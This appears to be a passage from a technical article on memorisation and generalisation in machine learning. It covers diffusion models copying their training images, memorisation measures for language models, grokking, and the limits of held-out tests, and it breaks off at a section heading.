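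For pictures of realistic size, one weight is usually close to 1 even under heavy noise. Suppose two training pictures of 80 by 80 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, differ by 0.1 at every pixel. Their squared distance is $6{,}400 \times 0.01 = 64$. If we add noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to the first picture, the weight of the second is typically about $e^{-64/0.5} = e^{-128} \approx 10^{-56}$ times that of the first.

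Once a single training picture has nearly all the weight, every step of the sampling program moves towards it. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, about 5% of the original distance is left after 300 steps (ignoring the added noise). The program ends at a training picture, and the random noise determines which one.

This behaviour is optimal if the process is "pick a training picture at random and add fresh noise", because $\hat R_\sigma$ is exactly the population risk under that process. Sampling then reproduces the process's distribution of pictures, in which each of the $n$ training pictures has probability $1/n$. But if the relevant process is the one that supplied the pictures, such as people taking photographs of faces, the same denoiser only copies the training pictures.

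$f^*$ can make large errors on new pictures. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues study the case in which the numbers of pictures and pixels grow in proportion. Given a noisy version of a new picture, $f^*$ returns the nearest training picture. They prove that, under a condition on how the data spread out, the squared error of $f^*$ is about twice that of a denoiser that always returns the average picture. After we subtract the average, the new picture and the training picture are nearly at right angles, so the squared error is about the sum of their squared lengths. Photographs of faces resemble each other more than these data do, so the ratio of the two errors is probably lower for them.

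### Two networks with no training pictures in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether trained networks behave like $f^*$. They took photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, reduced them to 80 by 80 pixels and removed duplicates. They trained two networks of the same design on two sets that shared no photographs, then generated a picture from each network using the same starting noise.

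With sets of 1 to 100 photographs, each network returned a near-copy of one of its own training pictures, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble pictures in either training set. At this size, the denoising error was also the same on training and test pictures at every noise level. The experiments also included photographs of bedrooms and a second network design.

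A network that followed $f^*$ could not behave like this, because its output would always depend on which photographs it had seen. One possible explanation is lack of capacity. The main network had 7.6 million parameters, while 1,000 photographs contain 6.4 million pixels and 100,000 contain 640 million, far more than the network could store exactly.

### Memorisation time

Much larger networks also generate new pictures if training stops early enough, so capacity is not the whole explanation. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained networks of about 500 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. The largest subset had 16,384 pictures, or about 50 million pixel values, so the networks had about ten times as many parameters as values to store.

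At first the error fell on both training and validation pictures. Then the two errors diverged, and the networks started to produce copies. The researchers counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. After 262,144 training steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest subset to 100% for smaller ones.

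Copying started later with more pictures, roughly in proportion to their number. If it starts after $T$ steps with 2,048 pictures, it should start after about $8T$ with 16,384. The network trained on 16,384 pictures produced no copies at the onset time, and around then its outputs were closest to CIFAR-10 as a whole, by a standard measure of quality and diversity. The same proportionality held for a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters, trained on 64 to 1,024 passages. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found it independently in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, mostly with pictures of faces.

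Favero and colleagues explain the delay with kernel regression, in which each component of the target takes its own time to learn. Features that all the pictures share affect the whole training objective, so the time to learn them doesn't depend on the number of pictures $P$. Copying requires something more local. Around each training picture, the network has to learn to pull slightly noisy images towards that picture, and this region accounts for only a share $1/P$ of the objective. The time to learn it is at least of order

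$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{P}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is. For $\nu = 1$, the value for a common type of network, halving the noise level doubles the time. In numerical tests with small networks, the onset came after almost the same number of steps whether each step used a few examples or all of them. It is therefore the number of steps that matters, and not how often the network sees each picture.

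The set sizes that Kadkhodaie and colleagues reported thus depend on the network and the length of training. Favero and colleagues repeated the two-network experiment with only 2,048 faces in each set and compared the outputs throughout training. The two networks generated nearly identical pictures early on, but later each network's pictures grew closer to its own training set, much as the transformers in the regression experiments lost their ability to handle new tasks.

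### Overfitting before copying

At least in theory, a network can also fit its training pictures almost perfectly without being able to copy them. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues follow training in a kernel model flexible enough to represent $f^*$ and find three phases, which depend on the number of dimensions $d$ (here, the number of pixel values). The last column gives the squared error on new pictures as a multiple of the error from always returning the average picture.

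| Training time | Error on training pictures | Output for a noisy new picture | Error on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $d$ | Falling | A cleaned-up version, based on how pixels vary together | Below 1 at its lowest |
| A higher power of $d$ | Close to zero | The average picture | 1 |
| Longer than any power of $d$ | As low as possible | The nearest training picture | 2 |

In the middle phase, the model has lost its ability to denoise new pictures but still denoises its training pictures almost perfectly. It makes narrow corrections around them, like the bumps in the function from the first section. This is harder than fitting $n$ labels in regression, because the corrections must be right for practically every noisy version of every training picture.

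These corrections have no effect on generation, because an image that starts as noise almost never comes close enough to a training picture to activate a correction. Its normalised overlap with each training picture stays of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, or about 0.01 for 10,000 pixels. The proof covers the first phase and the start of the second. Fitting the training data worsens predictions for new pictures at low noise levels, so it is not benign here, but it is also different from copying.

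There was no such long interval in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where copies appeared at about the time the validation error began to rise. The ratio of pictures to dimensions doesn't explain the difference, because the theory covers any fixed ratio. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values each, so the subsets had between 0.7 and 5.3 pictures per dimension. But the theory's time scales are limits for large $d$ and don't give a number of training steps for a particular dataset.

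The model is also much more limited than a real image generator. Before it memorises, its outputs follow a Gaussian distribution that depends only on the average and covariance of the data, so it loses everything else that makes a picture a face. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name three ways to overcome this limit: features learned in training, an architecture suited to images, and data that vary in only a few ways. The theory gives good reason to think that overfitting and copying are separate events, but it can't explain how a network learns to generate new faces.

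### What the architecture contributes

Part of that explanation lies in how image networks treat neighbouring pixels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe a denoiser as a procedure that splits a noisy image into patterns and shrinks each one. If a pattern has strength $s$ in the clean picture, the ideal factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

After denoising, a pattern twice as strong as the noise keeps 80% of its size, and a pattern half as strong as the noise keeps 20%. Denoising works well when a few patterns account for most of the picture. In networks trained on faces, the patterns were waves that ran along contours and across smooth areas. The researchers call such a set a *geometry-adaptive harmonic basis*.

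To test whether the networks prefer these patterns in general, the researchers trained them on artificial pictures for which theory gives the best achievable result. On pictures of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, where wave patterns are close to ideal, the networks' error fell with the noise level at almost the optimal rate. The networks did less well on pictures of a single disk. These pictures vary in only five ways (two coordinates, size and two brightness levels), so at low noise a denoiser needs just five patterns. The trained network found these five but also kept unnecessary wave patterns, which let some noise through.

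A third test shuffled the pixels of every face image in the same way. This leaves the distance between any two images unchanged, so $f^*$ would denoise the shuffled faces exactly as well as the originals. The trained network did substantially worse on the shuffled faces. Its success on ordinary faces must therefore depend on an inductive bias that $f^*$ lacks and that suits ordinary photographs but not shuffled ones.

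These networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of wave patterns in convolutional diffusion models but reports that transformers do not appear to share the preference. Transformers also generate good pictures, so this bias can't be the only one that works.

### Whether agreement means that both networks are right

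Two networks can agree because both have learned the distribution of faces or because both have the same bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variation between networks trained on different samples, and they acknowledge that this definition does not account for bias. A program that ignored its training data and always drew the same grey square would satisfy the definition.

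Favero and colleagues studied a less artificial case, training diffusion models on strings from an invented grammar. The grammar has five levels of rules and allows about $10^{16}$ strings. A program can check whether a string obeys the rules at each level. Learning the rules up to level $\ell$ takes about $16 \times 3^{\ell+1}$ training strings, which is 432 for level 2 and about 11,700 for level 5. With 1,024 strings, the model learned the lower levels but never the top two. Even so, two models trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings produced very similar outputs until they began to memorise.

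Those shared outputs were new but broke the higher rules. Later in training, the model produced strings that obeyed every rule, but only by copying training examples. The early faces in the two-network experiment with 2,048 photographs had a similar fault. They were plausible in their details but not as a whole.

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) calculates what agreement measures in a very simple generator. The data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1 + \beta$. That direction represents a main factor behind the data, such as the lighting in a set of photographs. The generator estimates the covariance from $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and uses it to turn noise into new samples.

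They compare two generators trained on separate examples in two ways. The *convergence overlap* $q$ measures how similar the outputs are when both start from the same noise, and $Q$ measures how well the two generators agree on the direction with the most variance. With $\gamma = n/d$,

$$Q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma < 1/\beta^2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta^2\gamma - 1}{\beta(1+\beta\gamma)} & \text{if } \gamma \ge 1/\beta^2. \end{cases}$$

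For large $d$, $q$ does not depend on $\beta$, because one direction among thousands contributes almost nothing to the outputs' overall similarity. The formulas give the following values for a generator without regularisation.

| Strength of the main factor, $\beta$ | Examples per dimension, $\gamma$ | Similarity of outputs, $q$ | Agreement on the main factor, $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
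| 0.5 | 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the two generators produce nearly the same outputs although neither has found the main factor. Generators can also find a strong factor well before their outputs agree, as in the first row. Maillard and Goldt relate the two quantities to different distances from the true distribution. A high $q$ means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, which averages the discrepancy over all directions. A high $Q$ means the discrepancy is small even in the direction where it is largest.

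A few broad patterns of light and dark dominate real photographs, and any two models agree on those early. Maillard and Goldt remove this effect by rescaling the frequencies in each picture. After this adjustment, agreement on the main factor rose sharply at a certain number of training pictures, both in their own diffusion models and in the pictures that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated.

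However, $Q$ also measures agreement. In the Gaussian model it indicates correctness, because the two generators make independent errors and can agree on a direction only by finding the true one. But networks with the same architecture may make the same errors. Maillard and Goldt give the example of two models that miss the same kinds of picture. Their outputs could be very similar but still far from the true distribution.

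The agreement on 100,000 faces is therefore strong evidence that neither network was copying or depended on the peculiarities of its own sample. It is weaker evidence that they learned the right distribution, because both had the same architecture. Agreement between a convolutional network and a transformer trained on separate sets would be more convincing, because the two appear to have different biases. Even then, both sets would come from a collection of celebrity photographs, so the agreement would not show how well either network represents other people's faces.

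## How memorisation is measured, and against what reference

A measure of memorisation compares how well a model reproduces a training example with how well it could reproduce it without having stored it. This baseline comes from a *reference process*, or from another model that stands in for it. The main measures for language models use different references and can give different results for the same model.

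### Verbatim reproduction

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a training text and check whether it continues the text word for word. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, use a common version called *k-extractability*. A passage is k-extractable if the model, given the passage's first $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words), produces the next $k$ exactly. The researchers set $k$ to 32 and tested Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public.

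The test makes sense for a private letter, which nobody could continue correctly from its first lines without having read it. It fails for text that follows a pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that can count will continue this list correctly even if the list wasn't in its training data. Prashanth and colleagues call such cases *reconstruction*. Their other two categories are *recitation*, where the training data contain at least six copies of the passage, and *recollection*, which covers everything else. Recollection rose from 4.49% of the extractable passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Reconstruction barely increased, so even the smallest models could probably continue simple patterns.

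Their filter for reconstruction covers only repetition and counting, so it would miss an example from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025): the question "What is $2^{100}$?" followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that produces the answer may have stored it or calculated it.

Morris and colleagues also trained small models on web text without duplicates and tried to extract both training passages and unseen ones. As the training set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it nearly matched the rate for unseen passages, so the remaining successes were due to predictable text. Extraction tests can also miss stored information: in some of their models no passage was extractable, yet a simple attack based on the model's loss could identify which passages had been in the training set, with a score of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5).

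The definition of k-extractability includes no reference, but calling a successful extraction "memorisation" assumes a process under which an exact continuation is very unlikely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) comes closer to stating this assumption. It loosely defines memorisation as placing "unusually high probability" on specific training sequences, which implies comparison with a baseline.

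### Leaving the example out

One possible baseline is the same model trained without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied this idea to text, much as Feldman and Zhang had applied it to images. Let $A(S)$ be the model that a training algorithm $A$ produces from a random subset $S$ of the data, and let $M(A(S), x)$ be its accuracy on the document $x$. Then

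$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

The first term averages over models that had $x$ in their training data, and the second over models that did not. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. In a collection of news articles, an old announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market report that shared its template with many other articles scored 0.04.

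The score depends on what else the data contain. Suppose that a model predicts 90% of a document's tokens correctly if it has seen at least one copy, and 30% otherwise. Each additional copy has a 25% chance of being in a random quarter of the data. If the collection contains $k$ other copies, the score is therefore

$$0.6 \times 0.75^k.$$

A unique document has a counterfactual score of 0.60, a document with one other copy scores 0.45, and one with ten other copies scores 0.03, although a model trained on the whole collection would predict all three equally well. In the real data, scores also tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39 between score and number of near-duplicates among about 38,000 news articles that had near-duplicates. Verbatim measures usually rise with the number of copies, so a private letter posted on ten websites could be easy to extract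 and still have a counterfactual score near zero.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter baseline. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from the grammar and context, so has less to memorise. For a language model, they train an otherwise identical model without the string in question and record the lowest loss it ever reaches on that string. *Contextual memorisation* begins when the original model's loss falls below that level.

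Suppose that after ten epochs, or passes through the training data, a model has a loss of 0.4 on a string. The twin's loss on the string is 0.8 by then, but was as low as 0.5 before the twin began to overfit.

| Measure | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | A fixed loss of 0.2 | Not memorised |
| Counterfactual | The twin's loss at the same epoch, 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5 |
| Contextual | The twin's lowest loss, 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2 |

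Ghosh and colleagues found such disagreements when they trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar. They followed three strings of different frequencies. By the recollection measure, the model memorised the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The other two measures gave the reverse order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar rules with other strings, so the twin predicts it well and the original model takes longer to outperform the twin.

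### Counting bits against a reference model

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. They start from *entropy*, written $H(X)$, which is the average number of bits needed to describe $X$. Let $X$ be the training data, $\Theta$ the process behind them and $\hat\Theta$ the trained model. The total information that the model holds about the data is

$$\text{mem}(X, \hat\Theta) = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\Theta).$$

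Part of this information concerns the process, and the rest concerns the particular sample. A person who already knows the process still needs $H(X \mid \Theta)$ bits to write down the sample. *Unintended memorisation* is the number of those bits that the trained model saves:

$$\text{mem}_U(X, \hat\Theta, \Theta) = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta).$$

Morris and colleagues subtract unintended memorisation, $\text{mem}_U$, from total memorisation, $\text{mem}$, and call the difference generalisation. If the reference can do arithmetic, the answer to "What is $2^{100}$?" adds nothing to unintended memorisation, because the reference can already produce it.

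Entropy describes random variables, whereas an auditor has one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, which they estimate by compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p$ bits. With a reference model $\theta$ and a trained model $\hat\theta$, the estimate for a text $x$ is

$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx -\log_2 p(x \mid \theta) + \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \theta),\, p(x \mid \hat\theta)\}.$$

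Suppose the trained model assigns a passage the probability $2^{-40}$. If the reference assigns it $2^{-100}$, the trained model has memorised 60 bits. A reference that assigns it $2^{-50}$ reduces the figure to 10 bits, and a reference that predicts the passage better than the trained model reduces it to zero.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training on random sequences, whose generating process they knew. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The total memorised rose with the size of the set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Storing parameters in 32 bits instead of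 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

Nobody knows the process that generates real text, so Morris and colleagues used two substitutes: a model of the same size trained on all the available data, and an "oracle", the model that compressed the test text best. The blog post *Paper Review* asks how different the results would be with another oracle. The most memorised passages suggest that the choice matters. In a model trained mostly on English text, 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. A reference model trained on more text in those languages, like the German speaker in the thought experiment, would probably predict the passages better and so reduce their scores.

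The blog post also gives an example in which just over half the information in a literal copy of the data counts as generalisation. Someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. The "model" stores the result of a single flip. It holds one bit about the data, of which 0.47 bits are unintended memorisation and 0.53 bits are generalisation, because one flip is good evidence about which coin was picked. The measure therefore divides up the information in a model regardless of how the model stores it.

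Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoid having to choose an oracle by writing the grammar themselves. Their strings have six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. Encoding a string takes 35.44 bits with uniform guessing and 20.93 with perfect knowledge of the grammar. A model can therefore save 14.51 bits per string by learning the grammar, and only savings beyond that count as specific to the training strings. The smallest of their three transformers stayed near this limit, while the largest went well past it on training strings and became worse at predicting new ones. If uniform guessing were the reference, all of these savings would look like memorisation.

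### Agreement with the training frequencies

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, use the training text itself as the reference. They pair a phrase $s^x$ from a question with a related phrase $s^y$ from its answer, and count how often the two occur in the same training document:

$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{\text{number of times } s^x \text{ and } s^y \text{ occur together}}{\text{number of times } s^x \text{ occurs}}.$$

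They ranked the pairs by this frequency and again by the probability that the language model gives to the answer phrase. *Distributional memorisation* is the correlation between the two rankings. It exceeded 0.35 for Pythia models on a set of trivia questions. They also tried the ∞-gram model as a second reference. This model predicts each token from the longest preceding stretch of text that occurs in the training data. With this reference, the correlation stayed below 0.25. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) later adopted the ∞-gram version.

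The reference also affects comparisons between tasks. Wang and colleagues divided a broad language-model benchmark into questions that mainly need knowledge and questions that mainly need reasoning. The knowledge questions showed clearly more memorisation when it was measured with three-token phrases, but the two groups were similar with five-token phrases.

A more basic difficulty is that a model with perfect knowledge of the process would also score highly. If 70% of past patients with a certain rash had measles, and 70% of future ones will too, a model that gives measles a probability of 70% agrees with both the records and the process. Nakkiran and Bansal observed a similar agreement between training frequencies and predictions on new images, and called it distributional *generalisation*. Wang and colleagues accept that models may do better on questions with more related training text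 because they generalise better. To look for a causal link, they used gradients to estimate how much individual training documents affected the answers. The effect was largest for trivia and smallest for translation, which supports their ranking of the tasks but does not distinguish storing the training data from learning a pattern well.

### Labels from a pseudorandom generator

The choice of reference can change the measured amount of memorised data by a factor of about 40, even when the model is fully known. Suppose a *pseudorandom generator* assigns one of ten labels to each of 50,000 pictures. The generator is a short program that combines a secret number, the *seed*, with a picture's pixels and returns a label that looks random. It always gives the same picture the same label and can also label new pictures.

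One natural reference treats every label as a random draw, the ten-class version of a coin flip. A model that reproduces all the labels then holds

$$50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

of memorised data. But anyone who knows how the labels came about can describe them with just the seed and the program. If the seed has 256 bits and the program takes 500 bytes, that is about 4,300 bits (the exact length depends on the programming language). No model can hold more information about the labels than the labels contain, so by this reckoning it has memorised at most 4,300 bits. If the reference includes the seed and the program, nothing is left to memorise.

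These counts do not show whether the model has learned the generator. The table compares a network that stores each label separately with one that runs the generator.

| | Stores every label | Runs the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Bits held about the labels, if they are random draws | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| Bits held about the labels, if the generator made them | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| Error on new pictures with randomly drawn labels | 90% | 90% |
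| Error on new pictures that the generator labels | 90% | 0% |

The bit counts are the same for both networks because both return every training label. Only new pictures labelled by the generator separate them.

In practice, training would not produce the second network if the generator were strong, so someone would have to build the generator into the network by hand. Cryptographers design strong generators so that nobody without the seed can feasibly tell the output from random draws, and no known method does so for the best ones. Trying all $2^{256}$ seeds, about $10^{77}$, would take far too long. With a weak generator, a few outputs can be enough to work out the rest.

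This is a good reason to prefer the figure of 166,000 bits for an ordinary trained network. Morris and colleagues mention the related idea of limiting the reference's computing power so that it counts only information it could use. A reference with realistic limits can't distinguish the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from random data. The same argument supports their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, even if a pseudorandom program supplied their random sequences. But the limit is part of the choice of reference, and someone who knows the seed can predict every label with very little computation.

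### Grokking and the case for looking inside

An engineer could tell the two networks in the table apart by inspecting their internals, without testing them on new pictures. This suggests defining memorisation by mechanism. On this definition, a network memorises if it looks answers up and generalises if it calculates them, whatever process produced the data.

The best-known evidence for such a definition comes from *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value, like hours on a clock. The networks soon fitted all the training sums but gave correct answers to new sums only much later. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had gone through this change and found that it added numbers using rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°.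 They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2. A network that works this way doesn't need to store an answer for each pair of numbers.

More recent work treats grokking as a race. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on division with remainders modulo a prime number $p$. They measured how long each took to solve new problems, and how long the same architecture took to fit an equal amount of random labels. The second time was roughly

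$$12\, e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs},$$

where $f$ is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's storage capacity. A dataset that fills 10% of the capacity takes about 37 epochs to memorise, and one that fills 50% takes about 3,100. Small models therefore learned to divide before they could have memorised the training set, even when they had enough room to store it. Larger models memorised first and showed grokking. The model size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, although it was consistently somewhat off. The fitted formulas also implied that no model would grok reliably for primes above about 168, and at 197 and 199 none of the tested sizes did.

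Song and Ye's experiments also show why knowing a network's mechanism can be more informative than counting bits. They define total memorisation relative to uniform guessing, so a network that has learned to divide perfectly gets the same score as one that stores every answer. For $p = 113$, that score is about 43,000 bits. They are aware of this problem and measure memorisation separately with random labels.

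These results bear on a dispute about whether models memorise before they generalise. Morris and colleagues report that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott disagree, because their transformers improved equally on training strings and new strings from the start. The two claims partly concern different things, since Morris and colleagues increased the size of the dataset, while Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. Song and Ye's work suggests that the order within a training run depends on the sizes of the model and the dataset.

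Inspecting a network establishes which calculation it performs, and therefore what it will answer on untried inputs, but not whether those answers are right. Suppose the training data contain only sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. No total exceeds 112, so the data fit both ordinary addition and addition modulo 113. If inspection finds rotations that wrap around at 113, we can predict that the network will answer 7 to $60 + 60$. That answer is correct if modular addition generated the data, but wrong if ordinary addition did.

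### Memorised errors built on addition

The mechanism-based definition also assumes that looking up an answer and calculating it are separate activities. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this assumption by training a small transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as $3012 + 2473 = 7143$ (the right answer is 5485). By the end of training, the network reproduced the wrong answers it was trained on and nearly always answered new sums correctly.

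Early in training, the network answered the altered examples correctly, although it had never been trained on the right answers to them. It began to give the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps, and even then its intermediate layers still computed the right one. Du and colleagues read off the network's prediction for the first digit at each layer. Just before the final layer, this prediction matched the correct sum in about 50% of the altered examples and the memorised answer in about 10%. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

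They also found neurons that influenced whether the network gave the memorised answer or the correct one. For $3536 + 4028$, the network had memorised the wrong answer, 6108 instead of 7564. One of these neurons normally responded strongly to totals between 7,000 and 9,000, but its activity for this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 during training. When the researchers replaced the activity in the later layers with values from before the network had memorised the errors, most of the memorised answers disappeared, while answers to new sums hardly changed.

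A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. To answer a new question, the network has to identify the mentor first. It could have memorised the wrong answers without doing so, but removing the mentor's identity from its internal state made those answers less likely too. The effect was smaller than on new questions. Disabling individual parts of the network also harmed memorised answers less than correct reasoning, which suggests that the network spreads what it memorises over many signals instead of keeping it in a simple table.

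Du and colleagues trained these small networks from scratch, so larger models may behave differently. But Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) reached a similar view of Pythia in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They suggest that a model may reconstruct memorised passages from features it uses for language in general, without any weights reserved for memorisation. If so, we cannot classify a network by checking whether it contains a lookup table, because the same components may both calculate and recall.

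Methods that inspect a network's internals also need a reference. Du and colleagues could look for the correct sum inside the network because they knew the task was addition, and they could identify the memorised errors because they had introduced them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott tested points in a network's internal space that correspond to no token. In the largest network they used for this test, the points between real tokens at first followed the grammar's categories but stopped after long training. This shows something about how the network changed. However, the grammar contains no such tokens, so the researchers had to decide what a sensible response to them would be.

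Even a complete description of a rule and its exceptions doesn't show whether the exceptions are errors. For example, a network might form the past tense of English verbs by adding "-ed". Given "go", its middle layers produce "goed" and its last layer changes this to "went". The mechanism resembles the one that turns 7564 into 6108, but "went" will be right whenever the verb comes up again. To tell whether the network has stored a fact or a mistake, the inspector has to know whether the process that supplies new cases will repeat the exception.

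## What a held-out test settles and what it leaves open

Most practitioners rely on a held-out test and never inspect a network's internals. The test shows when a model fits its training data but fails on new cases from the same collection. It cannot distinguish between two data-generating processes that agree throughout the collection and differ beyond it.

### A guarantee for one process

Suppose that a model errs on a share $\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)$ of $m$ test examples drawn independently from $P$, and that nobody used these examples to train or choose the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

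$$R_P(f) \le \hat R_{\text{test}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.012. A model that errs on 5% of the test examples therefore has a population risk of at most 6.2%. The bound holds for any number of parameters and any training method, so it doesn't depend on a theory of why deep learning works. The low test error also rules out the rival labelling that reversed every answer outside the training set, because under that labelling the model would get almost every test example wrong.

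The margin grows if developers reuse the test. If they try 1,000 models on the same 10,000 examples and keep the best, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(1000/\delta)$ and the margin rises from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which is still small.

The guarantee covers only the process that supplied the test examples. Let $Q$ be the process behind the cases that the model will meet in use, and suppose that no kind of case is more than $C$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

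$$R_Q(f) \le C\, R_P(f).$$

A classifier that errs on 0.1% of the collection could err on 20% of cases in use if all its mistakes are on night-time photographs and these become 200 times as common. If $Q$ includes cases that $P$ never produces, no finite $C$ exists and the test gives no bound. The test may also miss decisive cases that are present in the collection but rare. If two rules disagree on one case in 100,000, a test of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of including none of those cases.

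### Equal scores and different predictions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with about the same held-out score. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The table gives two pairs of values that fit the same early data, and the peak each pair implies.

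| $\beta$ per day | $D$ in days | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5% |

The two rules are "slow spread, long illness" and "fast spread, short illness". Holding out some of the early days as a test would not distinguish them, because both rules predict those days equally well. D'Amour and colleagues show two such rules whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Which rule training returns depends on the starting value of $D$, the duration of infection.

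They then looked for the same problem in large systems by retraining them and changing only arbitrary details. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in training.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
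|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

Presumably some networks rely more than others on fine detail that pixelation destroys. The standard test does not distinguish between them, and a network's score there was a poor guide to its rank on the altered images. Two networks typically gave different labels to 16% of the standard test images, though their accuracies were almost equal.

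Most of the accuracy loss in this table, however, comes from a weakness that all 50 networks shared and the standard test could not reveal. Accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points on average, and changing the seed moved it by only two or three. Underspecification accounts for these smaller differences between networks. D'Amour and colleagues consider changing the seed a conservative probe, though, because it reaches only a few of the models that would tie on the test.

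Their genetic example has a clearer pair of rules for predicting eye pressure. People usually inherit certain neighbouring gene variants together, so a model can use either a variant that affects the eye or a neighbour that merely accompanies it. The researchers built 1,000 models from different sets of variants. The models' scores were similar on British test subjects but varied much more on other people in the same database, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

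The medical image results are more mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. They diverged more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, some of the variation between skin types was no larger than chance would produce.

A held-out test can also give the wrong rule a higher score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predict the diagnosis in both the training and test images, so a network that ignored them could score worse on the test. But new patients would have no such marks if the network examined them before a doctor did.

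### The coin and the end of the level

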